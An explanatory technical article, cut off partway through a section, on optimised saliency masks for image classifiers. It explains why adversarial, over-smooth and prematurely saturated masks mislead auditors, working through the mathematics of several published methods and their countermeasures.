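# Failure modes of optimised saliency maps: adversarial, over-smooth and prematurely saturated masks

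## How a saliency map is found by optimising a mask

A saliency map is a picture, the same size as an image that a classifier has labelled, in which brighter pixels mark the parts of the image that mattered more to the label. People who audit image classifiers use these maps to check what a classifier relied on. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give an example of why this is useful. If only the "polar bear" photographs in a dataset contain snow, a classifier can label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Its perfect accuracy would hide the problem, but a saliency map that highlights the snow would reveal it.

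One way to make the map is to take the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would move if that pixel changed very slightly. This sensitivity doesn't quite answer the auditor's question. As Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, a pixel can have a large gradient even though the same information sits elsewhere in the image, and a pixel with a small gradient can still be necessary. A second family of methods hides part of the image, runs the classifier again, and searches for the edit that best preserves or best destroys the classifier's answer. A mask records that edit and serves as the saliency map.

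### Mask, fill-in and composite image

A mask $m$ is an array with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 replaces it. Since a classifier needs a complete image as input, something has to stand where the removed pixels were. This is the fill-in $b$, which many papers call the baseline: a blurred copy of the photograph, say, or a flat colour. What the classifier receives is the composite image

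$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b,$$

where $x$ is the original and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Take a single pixel of a greyscale photograph with brightness 200, and let the fill-in have brightness 80 at the same place. With a mask value of 1 the composite pixel is 200, and with 0 it is 80. With 0.75 it is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 80 = 170, a value that occurs in neither image. Intermediate values exist because the search works by small adjustments, and a strict keep-or-remove switch cannot move by a small amount.

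Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set out the version of this method that most later work builds on. They tried three fill-ins: a constant colour, random noise and blur. Their blur departs slightly from the formula above, because they blur each pixel more widely as its mask value falls instead of mixing the photograph with one fixed blurred copy. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, tried both variants and got better results from mixing. Trędowicz and colleagues use two fill-ins made from the same photograph, a heavily blurred copy and a "distractor" made by warping, flipping and recolouring the image.

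None of these fill-ins is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal observe that filling a hole with flat green may remove one piece of evidence and add another, because green suggests grass, which raises the probability of classes such as "giraffe". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide credit for a prediction among its inputs, makes the same point with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Compared with the reference $(0,0)$, each variable gets half the credit. Compared with $(1,0)$, the second variable gets all of it. Both divisions are valid, each for its own reference. A mask likewise explains the difference between a photograph and a particular fill-in, so a different fill-in can give a different mask.

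### The objective, term by term

Fong and Vedaldi describe two searches. In deletion, the algorithm removes as little of the image as it can so that the class is lost. In preservation, it keeps as little as it can while the class survives. Write $f_c(\tilde{x})$ for the probability that the classifier assigns to class $c$ when it receives the composite image. Leaving aside one refinement, the deletion search looks for the mask that minimises

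$$\lambda_1 \sum_u \bigl(1-m(u)\bigr) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta \;+\; f_c(\tilde{x}),$$

where $u$ runs over the positions in the mask.

The last term is the class score, which falls as the composite stops looking like class $c$ to the classifier. The first term is the removed area. Without it, the search could lower the class score by deleting the whole image. The middle term penalises ragged masks by measuring how sharply neighbouring mask values differ. It is a form of total variation, one of several smoothness priors. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight area and roughness relative to the class score. Fong and Vedaldi also average the class score over random shifts of the image against the mask, of up to a few pixels, so that the mask can't depend on exact alignment.

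For preservation, two signs change. The objective now penalises the area the mask keeps, $\lambda_1 \sum_u m(u)$, and subtracts $f_c(\tilde{x})$ instead of adding it, so a high class probability lowers the total.

In most of their experiments, Fong and Vedaldi optimise a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, which they enlarge to the size of the image, with $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$. This value makes the area penalty weak. On the formula as written, deleting all 784 cells adds about 0.08 to the objective, while driving a confident class probability from near 1 to near 0 lowers it by about 1. The search will therefore delete much of the image for a modest drop in the score, and the smoothness term and the coarse grid are the main constraints on the mask's shape.

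Gradient descent finds the mask. The algorithm starts from some initial mask, computes how the objective would change if each mask value rose slightly, moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. Ignoring smoothness, the derivative of the deletion objective at position $u$ is

$$-\lambda_1 + \bigl(x(u)-b(u)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial \tilde{x}(u)}.$$

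The second part is the pixel's contribution to the class probability, which is the difference between the original and the fill-in multiplied by the classifier's sensitivity there. If this exceeds the penalty $\lambda_1$, the step lowers $m(u)$ and the pixel starts to disappear. Otherwise the pixel comes back. For the pixel above, the difference is 200 − 80 = 120. If each unit of brightness adds 0.00001 to the class probability, restoring the pixel adds 0.0012. This is twelve times the penalty, so the search removes the pixel.

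Fong and Vedaldi take 300 such steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. They start with the smallest disc in the centre of the image that produces 99% of the drop in class score that blurring the whole image would. On a photograph of a flute, the finished mask reduces the probability that GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier from the mid-2010s, assigns to the flute class from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

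The objective is not convex and can have many local minima, so descent may stop at a poor one, and a different starting mask may lead to a different result. The formula above uses the classifier's sensitivity at the current composite image, not at the original photograph. The search therefore shows how the classifier responds to partly erased images, and the investigator has to decide what those responses imply about the original.

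Researchers still use this approach on newer models. Trędowicz and colleagues run a preservation search of up to 2,000 steps per image on vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. Their objective is the squared difference between the model's outputs on the composite and on the original, plus a penalty on the share of the image the mask may keep. They caution that such a mask shows regions that suffice *together with* the composite the search used, including its fill-in. This caveat applies equally to the older work. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) applies mask optimisation to models that give text answers to questions about images.

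### Keeping enough and removing enough

The smallest region that preserves a class is often different from the smallest region whose removal destroys it. Dabkowski and Gal show this with a photograph of several seals. The smallest region that keeps the class contains only one seal's face and whiskers, so little that a person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier is still more than 90% confident. The smallest region whose removal destroys the class is far larger because it has to cover all the seals.

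If either of two objects is enough for the label, preservation keeps one of them, and which one may depend on chance, while deletion must remove both. If the label needs both objects, preservation must keep both, but deletion need only remove the easier one. Sagemüller and Verdier report that some classifications are so secure in practice that almost any remnant of the image preserves them, while others are so brittle that almost any removal breaks them. It is then undetermined which part to keep longest in the first case, or which to remove first in the second.

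A region that produces a label by itself may no longer produce it when more of the image is shown. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define a sufficient set as a minimal set of pixels that yields the original label when everything else is masked, and a necessary set as a minimal set whose masking changes the label. In one of their examples, ResNet50, another widely used convolutional network, labels a photograph "ladybug", and a small patch of the photograph is sufficient for that label. Adding at most twenty more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "eft", a young newt, and restoring the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug". Showing more of the image can therefore reduce support for the true label, so a successful preservation mask is rather little evidence of how the classifier treats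 images that show more than the mask keeps but less than the whole original.

How much of an image is enough also depends on the standard used. With their own tool, Kelly and Chockler find that about 4% of the pixels are enough on average to reproduce the label. Reproducing the label with the original confidence, using a set of pixels that is also necessary, takes about 53%. In one photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient patch gets the right label with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. Treating that patch as everything the classifier used would leave out most of what produced the 0.6 confidence.

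One response is to require both properties of a single mask. Dabkowski and Gal do this by including two class-score terms in one objective. The first rewards a high probability when only the selected region remains, and the second penalises any probability that remains when only that region is removed. The 2025 work on vision-language models also optimises one map for both purposes, and reports that this is simpler and more stable than combining two masks.

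### From one mask to an ablation path

A single mask also hides how the classifier behaves on the way there. Sagemüller and Verdier therefore optimise a whole sequence of masks, which they call an ablation path. Time $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and the path assigns a mask $\varphi(t)$ to each moment, under three conditions. At $t=0$ the mask keeps everything and at $t=1$ it keeps nothing. A pixel's mask value may fall or stay the same but never rise, so nothing comes back once it has gone. And the path removes equal area in equal time, so that at $t=0.3$ exactly 30% of the image is gone, counting partly removed pixels in proportion. (Sagemüller and Verdier write masks the other way round, with 1 for the fill-in; the conditions are the same after conversion.)

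The simplest ablation path fades the entire photograph evenly into the fill-in. An optimised path removes some regions before others, and the order of removal serves as the explanation.

The basic score of a path is the classifier's output averaged along it:

$$P(\varphi) = \int_0^1 f_c\bigl(\varphi(t)\odot x + (1-\varphi(t))\odot b\bigr)\,dt.$$

If five evenly spaced composites get class probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.02, the score is roughly their mean, 0.65. For an idealised classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, and switches from 1 to 0 once along the path, the score is the fraction of the image removed when the output switches. Maximising the score then means finding the largest part of the image that can be removed without losing the class, so Fong and Vedaldi's preservation search is a special case of maximising this score.

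Sagemüller and Verdier define four versions of the score:

- The retaining score is the average just given. It is high when the class survives through most of the removal.
- The dissipating score is 1 minus that average. It is high when the path destroys the class early, and it corresponds to deletion.
- The contrastive score adds the retaining score of a path to the dissipating score of its opposite, in which kept and removed regions change places at every moment. It rewards regions that hold the class when they are present and lose it when they are absent.
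- The boundary-straddling score belongs to a pair of paths, one retaining and one dissipating, with a penalty on the distance between them. The pair closes in from both sides on the decision boundary, the border in image space where the classifier's answer changes.

The search again uses gradient steps, and after each step the algorithm repairs any violation of the three conditions. Each path takes about 50 steps of about 20 classifier evaluations, or about a thousand evaluations in total. But an investigator can then step through the composites and see the classifier's output at every stage of the removal.

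### When the best mask is a wrong answer

There is no ground truth for which pixels a deep network used, so researchers often check saliency maps against human annotations. The most common check is the pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016). The method being tested produces a map for each object class present in an image, and only the map's highest point counts. If that point lies on an annotated object of the class, the result is a hit, and otherwise a miss. Accuracy is the share of hits, computed per class and then averaged over classes. *There and Back Again* (2020) describes a common implementation, which allows a tolerance of 15 pixels and also reports results on a "difficult" subset of images in which the annotated class covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. Near-binary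 masks have no single highest point, so *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) computes masks of four different areas, adds them up and blurs the sum. A path of masks must also be reduced to one map, for instance by averaging the masks or by taking the smallest one under which the class still ranks first. The pointing game tests whether a map agrees with where people see the object, which may not be where the classifier found its evidence.

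Adversarial examples are the main reason to doubt a mask with an excellent score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports that a hardly perceptible perturbation, found by maximising a network's prediction error, can make the network misclassify an image. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different data, so the effect was not specific to one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traces the effect mainly to the networks' largely linear behaviour. In a linear function small changes add up: if 150,000 input values each move by 0.01 in the harmful direction, and the typical weight on each is 0.01, the output moves by 15, although no single value has visibly changed. The subject is still open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial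 Perturbations* (2026) appeared this year. The search for an adversarial example follows the gradient of a classifier's output to an image that moves the output as far as possible, and a mask search does much the same by adjusting the mask.

A mask can therefore solve its optimisation problem and still mislead the investigator. The problem asks for a small, smooth mask whose composite gets a certain score, but the investigator wants to know what led the classifier to its answer on the original image. Sagemüller and Verdier state that connecting the two requires assuming that every masked version of the image is classified either differently or as before *and for the same reasons*. Nobody can verify this assumption for a black-box model, and they add that in general it is false. An artefact is a feature of the mask that comes from the search, the fill-in or the smoothing rather than from the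 evidence behind the original classification.

A surprising mask can still show what the classifier relies on. In a photograph that GoogLeNet labels "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask picks out the spoon instead of the sauce-filled jar. When they blurred boxes by hand, a box placed according to the mask lowered the class probability from 0.610 to 0.015, while a comparison box lowered it only to 0.351. The "chocolate sauce" training images also seemed to contain more spoons than jars, so the spoon was probably evidence for the label. Because artefacts can look sensible, a mask's appearance is a poor guide to whether it reflects real evidence.

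Many bad masks result from one of three failures. An adversarial mask scores well because the composite image misleads the classifier, so it may not show what the classifier used in the original image. An over-smooth mask omits evidence, or shows it as too wide or in the wrong place. A prematurely saturated mask has values that became stuck near 0 or 1 before the search found which pixels matter.

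## Adversarial masks: scores gained by altering the image

A mask can create new patterns in a photograph, even though it only sets the proportions in which the original and the fill-in mix. The classifier responds to these patterns as it does to any others in the composite. If one of them improves the score, a search that follows the classifier's gradient is likely to find it.

### Small changes that add up

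For example, a linear classifier might receive images of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and compute a logit, the number that a sigmoid function turns into a probability, by adding one contribution per pixel. Half of the pixels contribute +0.01 relative to the fill-in and the other half −0.01, with the signs scattered randomly over the image. The classifier gives the photograph a probability of 0.95, which corresponds to a logit of 2.94.

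Suppose a deletion search lowers the mask value of each of the 25,088 positive pixels from 1 to 0.98. Each pixel loses 2% of its contribution, or 0.0002, for a total loss of 25,088 × 0.0002 ≈ 5.0. The logit falls to −2.07 and the probability to about 0.11. No pixel has moved more than 2% of the way to the fill-in. For a pixel with brightness 200 and a fill-in of 80, that is a change of 2.4 units, which nobody would notice.

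The evidence in this example has no particular location, so this mask can't show one. Because the positive and negative contributions cancel, replacing the whole photograph with the fill-in would leave the probability at 0.95. Replacing a solid 22 × 22 pixel square would typically shift the logit by only about 0.2.

The usual penalties do little to discourage the faint speckle. Removing 2% of each of 25,088 pixels counts as the same area as removing 502 pixels completely. This is about 1% of the image and roughly the size of the solid square, so the area penalty is nearly the same for both. A roughness penalty that squares the differences between neighbouring pixels, like the one in Dabkowski and Gal's objective, is about 20 for the speckle and 88 for the square, so it penalises the speckle less.

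Although deep networks aren't linear, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed ordinary adversarial examples to the networks' largely linear behaviour, and the sum above is the same effect. A mask has less freedom than an ordinary adversarial perturbation because it can move a pixel only towards its fill-in and must move the pixel's three colour values together. With 50,176 pixels to adjust, that restriction barely hinders the search.

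### New edges, telling shapes and ghosts

Stronger mask values leave visible structure. The composite may have an edge that the photograph lacks where a kept area meets a removed one, and image classifiers rely heavily on edges. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a network correctly labels a photograph "barn". A preservation search without a smoothness constraint produces a mask whose edges form an artificial barn, which is partly why the composite keeps its label.

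Even a mask that nobody optimised can have this effect. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023) blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and measured ResNet-50's accuracy as they removed more patches. Accuracy averaged over the whole removal was 0.340 when they removed the most salient patches first, but only 0.181 when they removed patches in random order. Removing the most salient patches first should have done more damage, because they hold the best evidence. They attribute the result to scattered black squares looking like a maze or a crossword, both of which are ImageNet classes, whereas the salient patches tend to form one connected hole.

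They then repeated the test with their own technique, layer masking, which runs the network only on the part of the image that remains. At each layer, it fills a narrow border around the kept region with averages of neighbouring kept values to avoid an abrupt edge, then passes an updated mask to the next layer. Average accuracy rose to 0.577 for random removal and 0.484 for salient-first removal, so the black patches themselves had caused much of the earlier loss. Salient-first removal reduced accuracy more than random removal, as one would expect.

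The outline of a hole can also reveal the missing object's label, because removing a pair of sunglasses along their exact contour leaves a hole shaped like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each object-shaped mask into quarters and moved them to the opposite corners, which keeps the removed area and the fill colour but destroys the outline. For classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, the results indicated that the network used the outline of a black or grey hole to recover the missing object's label. The fill colour can have the opposite effect and lead the network to a wrong label. With a black fill, the network often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse. Depending on the class, an auditor could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much the network relies on what remains of the image.

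Training on images with grey patches makes a network less sensitive to grey fill-ins, but in the same experiments the network still used their outlines for some classes. Vision transformers handled missing patches better than ResNet-50 did, even when the ResNet used layer masking. Layer masking is also hard to combine with mask optimisation as it stands, because it requires masks of zeros and ones, while a gradient search needs the values in between. Its original tests used LIME, an explanation method that switches whole segments of an image on and off.

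Intermediate mask values are also a problem, because a value of 0.5 doesn't reliably mean "half of the evidence". Sagemüller and Verdier compare a half-removed object to a person half-blended into a picture of a hallway. A human viewer would probably see a ghost rather than a person who is 50% present. Classifiers, too, may assign such blends to entirely different classes, since the blends lie far from any natural photograph.

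### The tabby cat and the early countermeasures

Fong and Vedaldi were the first to report that mask searches find such artefacts. When they ran their deletion search on GoogLeNet without precautions, it tended strongly towards finely structured masks that made the network fail. They found these failures interesting but irrelevant to their aim of describing the network under normal operating conditions.

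Dabkowski and Gal, working in parallel in 2017, give the clearest example of the problem. They start with a photograph that a classifier confidently recognises as a "tabby cat". After they apply an adversarial mask, the photograph looks almost unchanged and the cat is still plainly visible, but the classifier no longer recognises a tabby cat. The mask is excellent by the standard of the deletion search, since it removes almost nothing and the class score collapses, but it is worthless as an explanation.

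One of Fong and Vedaldi's countermeasures is jitter, the averaging over random shifts that their objective includes. In symbols, the class score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[f_c(\Phi(x_\tau, m))\bigr],$$

where $x_\tau$ is the photograph shifted by a small random offset $\tau$ and $\Phi$ applies the mask. The linear classifier above shows why this helps. Once the photograph has moved by a pixel, the mask's 2% reductions fall on positive and negative pixels about equally often. The logit then typically changes by about 0.02, not 5.0, and the probability stays at 0.95. A mask that covers a whole object still covers nearly all of it after the same shift. Jitter thus removes patterns that depend on exact alignment, but it has little effect on coarser ones. A barn-shaped outline remains barn-shaped when the photograph moves three pixels behind it.

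For this reason Fong and Vedaldi combined jitter with a smoothness prior, using a total-variation penalty and a coarse mask. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of removal-based explanations, describes all of these as precautions against adversarial solutions and calls them key to the method's visually compelling results. Some of what makes a published mask look convincing therefore comes from the constraints rather than the classifier.

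Dabkowski and Gal concentrate on the fill-in. Multiplying the photograph by a mask is equivalent to using a black fill-in, which lets the mask create fine detail by darkening individual pixels. If the fill-in is a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, the mask can only add blur, so high-frequency artefacts are much harder to create. However, blurring removes little from scenes with few fine details, such as a seashore or mountains. They also propose a random flat colour with added noise. In the linear example, a new random fill-in would change which pixels count as positive, so a speckle fitted to one draw would fail on the next. They claim only that this makes a reliable artefact "slightly harder" to produce, and they recommend a smoothness penalty alongside these measures.

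To check a finished map, they avoid masks altogether. They take the tightest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, cut it out of the original photograph, resize it and give it to the classifier. The score is

$$s = \log\bigl(\max(a, 0.05)\bigr) - \log p,$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image area and $p$ is the probability of the class on the crop. Lower is better. A speckle spread over the whole photograph gains nothing here. Its rectangle is the entire image, so $a = 1$ and the score is the same as for no explanation at all. The crop does bring in everything else inside the rectangle, and resizing it distorts its proportions, so the test is more informative about a region than about the exact shape of a mask.

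### Folds in the decision boundary

Sagemüller and Verdier explain geometrically why a gradient search finds these solutions so easily. They treat every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value. In their account, the decision boundary in this space is crinkled, a little like a fractal, so parts of another class's region can lie far closer to the photograph than most of that region does.

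They think that these parts are thin folds, not isolated islands. A retaining path loses score whenever the class is lost, so it would lose score on the way to an island, because it would have to leave the region of its class. It can enter a fold without any loss, because a fold is connected to the rest of the region.

Suppose we search for a path that keeps the label "dog" for as long as possible. Along most paths, the label changes once, say, half of the photograph has been removed. But a thin fold of the dog region may extend much further towards the fill-in, and the composites inside it may show very little of the dog and still get the label. The longer the path stays in the fold, the higher its score, so the gradient steps move the path into it. The rule that removed pixels never return doesn't prevent this. Near the end, the path has to leave the fold, and it reaches the fill-in from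 a completely different direction than an ordinary path would. If the investigator uses the last mask that keeps the label as the saliency map, that map describes the fold and may have little to do with the dog. For deletion, the problem is a fold of some other class that extends back towards the photograph, so that a very small removal is enough to cross into it.

The picture is a two-dimensional sketch of a space with perhaps 150,000 dimensions, and Sagemüller and Verdier acknowledge that it is crude. The supporting evidence is indirect. They observed adversarial paths under the retaining, dissipating and contrastive scores, while the boundary-straddling score was more reliable. This fits the explanation, since its two neighbouring paths would have to be adversarial for two different classes at the same time. In a small pointing-game test on 100 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes,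 a retaining path scored 30.2%, barely more than the 26.5% for always pointing at the centre of the image. A boundary-straddling pair scored 48.3%, though with a slightly different amount of smoothing. Sagemüller and Verdier note that two paths could still both go wrong in compatible ways.

Another way to avoid the folds is not to follow the gradient. RISE, a method from 2018, runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the resulting score. Sagemüller and Verdier think this averages out the contributions of adversarial masks rather than excluding them, while masks that cover real evidence tend to agree with one another. Even the random masks have to be smooth, or the adversarial contributions dominate and the average looks like noise.

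### Limiting the change inside the network

More recent remedies try to block adversarial solutions while relying less heavily on the shape of the mask. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2021) start from the adversarial perturbation. They ask why the smallest change that turns a "bird" into something else affects pixels all over the image, when one would expect it to affect the bird.

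They consider two causes. One is the sum of many small changes described above. The other is exploding gradients, where a deep network amplifies some changes at layer after layer. If each of 20 layers enlarges a change by a factor of 1.5, the output changes by more than 3,300 times the original amount. A search for the smallest effective change will favour the directions that the network amplifies most.

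Their remedy penalises amplification. They use no mask or fill-in, and search directly for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\bigl(M(x')-T\bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda'\sum_{l}\|a_l(x')-a_l(x)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\|x'-x\|^2 .$$

Here $M$ is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. In most experiments the target $T$ is −2, meaning that another class should outscore the original by two. The middle term is a perceptual distance that measures how much the activations $a_l$, the outputs of the network's intermediate layers, have changed. It therefore penalises perturbations that start small and grow as they pass through the network. The saliency map is the size of the change at each pixel, usually after some blurring.

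The penalty improved the maps on every benchmark tested. Pointing-game accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.1%. The insertion test restores pixels to a blurred copy of the image, most salient first, and averages the classifier's response. Its score rose from 0.42 to 0.54 for unblurred maps. In the deletion test, which turns pixels grey in the same order, the score fell from 0.10 to 0.07 (lower is better). Applying the penalty to more layers concentrated the perturbation more closely on the object.

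The remedy needs access to the inside of the network, so it doesn't work for a classifier that an auditor can only query. Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise, and how much to blur, by comparing benchmark results, and they arrived at different layers for different tests. An auditor without annotated images can't repeat that procedure. A strong penalty could also make the search less likely to remove the real evidence, because removing it must change some internal activations too.

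Even with the penalty, the perturbations remain invisible to the human eye, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that slight changes to many pixels can still add up to a new label. For example, the penalty gives no protection for the linear classifier with 50,176 pixels, because the classifier has no intermediate layers and the perceptual term disappears.

### Masking shearlet coefficients in place of pixels

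Kolek and colleagues changed what the mask acts on. Their method, ShearletX, first rewrites the image as a combination of shearlets. A shearlet is a small elongated ripple with a particular position, size and direction, and its coefficient measures how strongly the image matches it. The transform is reversible, so the coefficients contain the whole image. The search maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_u\, f_c\Bigl(S^{-1}\bigl(m\odot S(x)+(1-m)\odot u\bigr)\Bigr)-\lambda_1\|m\|_1-\lambda_2\bigl\|S^{-1}\bigl(m\odot S(x)\bigr)\bigr\|_1 .$$

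$S$ is the shearlet transform and $S^{-1}$ its inverse. The mask $m$ now has a value for each coefficient, and noise $u$, matched to the mean and variance of the image's coefficients, replaces what the mask removes. The penalties limit how many coefficients the mask keeps and how much brightness remains in the resulting picture. Without a smoothness penalty, the method can separate fine details that overlap in space. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, it keeps the harp without the child.

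The case against artificial edges rests on a theorem. It models an edge by the wavefront set $\mathrm{WF}(x)$, which is, roughly, the set of all positions and directions in which the image $x$ changes abruptly. For a continuous image $x$ and a bounded mask on its shearlet coefficients, let $\hat{x}$ be the masked image. Then

$$\mathrm{WF}(\hat{x}) \subset \mathrm{WF}(x),$$

so masking creates no new edges. The proof uses a known property of shearlets. At a position and direction without an edge, the coefficients shrink faster than any power of the scale as the shearlets become finer. To create an edge there, the mask would have to make them shrink more slowly, and multiplying them by bounded numbers can't do that. A pixel mask has no such restriction. If it switches from 1 to 0 halfway across a blank white wall and the fill-in is black, the composite has a sharp edge in the middle of the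 wall.

The theorem covers continuous images, while a digital photograph has a finest scale at which the shrinking has to stop. Kolek and colleagues therefore measured the effect with a hallucination score:

$$\mathrm{HS}=\frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation that are not edge pixels in the image}}{\text{edge pixels in the image}}.$$

If a photograph has 5,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 1,000 edge pixels that the photograph lacks, the score is 0.2. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 classifier, pixel masks without smoothness constraints scored extremely high, while very smooth pixel masks scored close to zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, but its worst cases were far better than those of the unconstrained masks. It took about five times as long to run as the smooth pixel masks.

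A mask can also change the logit without creating an edge. A linear classifier's logit can be written as a sum over shearlet coefficients, and the theorem allows a mask to change it by weakening every helpful coefficient by 2%, which creates no edge. The hallucination score would probably miss the pixel version too, because a change of two brightness units is too faint for most edge detectors. The score is also computed only on the part of the image that the mask keeps, whereas the classifier received that part mixed with noise during the search.

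Selecting from an image's real edges can also create a figure that isn't in the whole photograph. Kolek and colleagues show two misclassified images in which ShearletX brings out a crab from a group of hangers and an iron from a soccer ball. They interpret these shapes as what the network detected. They may be right, and the result would then be valuable because the other methods they compared didn't reveal the shapes. But a search for lines that support the label "crab" could also assemble a crab from lines that had little effect on the original classification. The absence of new edges doesn't show which happened.

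### Training a network to draw the masks

A mask optimised for a single image can adapt to accidental details of that image's pixels, which Dabkowski and Gal call overfitting. They trained a second network on 250,000 ImageNet images to produce a mask in one step from an image and a class name, using the same kind of objective that a search would use on a single image. An adversarial speckle depends on the signs of thousands of pixel contributions, which differ between photographs, so a network would have to learn how to work them out for each new image. This is possible in theory, but they argue that in practice the network acts as a regulariser because it makes some patterns much more likely than others. They also drew a new fill-in every time, a blurred copy in half the cases and a random colour with noise in the rest, so that the network couldn't adapt to any one of them.

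The mask network also learned a different shortcut during training. At first it masked the dominant object regardless of the class requested. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by requesting a false class in 30% of cases and rewarding an empty mask. The weakness of this approach is that a network trained on a quarter of a million photographs can learn what objects generally look like, so a mask that closely fits an object may reflect that knowledge rather than the classifier being examined.

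Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, also train a separate network, the Explainer, which produces a mask for every class at once while the classifier stays frozen. The Explainer's design comes from image segmentation, but they train it from scratch to avoid importing knowledge of object outlines from elsewhere. Their training objective uses the correct labels rather than the classifier's predictions, and they assume that the classifier performs very well on its training images. Using the correct labels is convenient for comparing masks with annotated objects, but it is a weaker basis for explaining the classifier's mistakes. The objective also retains an area penalty and a total-variation penalty, the latter to make the masks look smooth and free of artefacts.

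Another approach retrains the classifier as well. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, adopt a proposal by Zolna and colleagues. The classifier keeps training on masked images while the experimenters save copies of it, and the mask network trains against copies drawn from this pool. A pattern that exploits a weakness in one copy may fail on another. The protection is incomplete, since adversarial perturbations can transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues found.

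The masks still differed greatly. With one pair of objectives, which rewarded a high class probability for the kept region and a low one for the rest of the image, masks covered 11.6% of the image on average when trained against a fixed classifier and 52.1% when trained against the pool. The error in locating objects fell from 38.0% to 33.8% with the pool. Phang and colleagues also found the pool masks more contiguous. One would expect this if some of the small masks had succeeded by exploiting the fixed classifier.

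It would also happen if the pool version had a different target, and Phang and colleagues state that it does. Training against a fixed classifier searches for the regions that matter to that classifier, whereas training against a pool searches for all regions that might matter to any classifier of the kind, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise the same objection to retraining in general, because a retrained model is only a surrogate for the original. For example, an auditor might suspect that a polar bear classifier detects snow. Retraining on images with the snow masked out could teach the new copies to recognise the bear. A mask network trained against them might then highlight the bear, while the deployed classifier still relied on the snow.

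### Protection in the methods of 2025 and 2026

Newer classifiers still need these precautions. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, explain convolutional networks and a vision transformer with a small mask-producing network. They train it from scratch for each image, so it lacks the protection that Dabkowski and Gal gained by training on many images. The objective includes most of the older defences. One term keeps the classifier's activations on the masked image close to those on the original, much as Elliott and colleagues' perceptual distance does. Another encourages the label to stay the same when random noise replaces the removed pixels, and a third penalises total variation. When Suhail and colleagues varied these terms, they needed the total-variation penalty to get explanations free of noise. With the area penalty alone, the masks often broke up into scattered speckles.

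The weights of the terms also vary widely. In five published examples covering several classifiers, the weight on total variation ranges from 2.7 to 35. A researcher with a new image would have to choose a value in that range without knowing which one excludes artefacts.

The 2026 search by Trędowicz and colleagues also guards against adversarial masks by using two fill-ins, which make it harder for a mask to depend on the peculiarities of either. By cautioning readers about the composite, they in effect admit that the problem remains.

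The EXP-CAM results contain a sign of adversarial masking. ConvNeXt's confidence for a photograph of Granny Smith apples rises from 0.10 to 0.62 when the image is masked, and EfficientNet's confidence for a window shade rises from 0.22 to 0.78. Suhail and colleagues attribute a similar rise in another example to the removal of irrelevant background. This is plausible here, since the window-shade photograph also contains a bird, which the network could have labelled instead. But the search rewarded a high probability for the class, so a mask that partly exploited the network would produce the same rise. Either way, the masked image doesn't reproduce the original decision. An auditor who wants to know why ConvNeXt's confidence in the apples was only 0.10 gets an explanation of its much higher confidence on a different image.

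## Over-smooth masks: what smoothness hides and displaces

A smoothness prior ties each mask value to the values around it. This makes adversarial masks harder to build, which is why most mask searches include one. The prior also limits the shapes a correct mask can take.

### How shared values weaken a speckle

The linear classifier from the previous section had 50,176 pixels that each added or subtracted 0.01, and a search that adjusted every pixel separately lowered its logit by 5.0 with changes of only 2%. Suppose we instead divide the image into 784 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and give each block a single mask value. Because the signs are random, most of the 64 contributions in a block cancel, leaving a total of typically about 0.08, positive or negative. The search can still lower the mask value of every block with a positive total to 0.98, but those totals add up to only about 25, compared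 with 251 for the positive pixels taken separately. The logit therefore falls by about 0.5 and the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.92, whereas the pixel-by-pixel search lowered it to 0.11.

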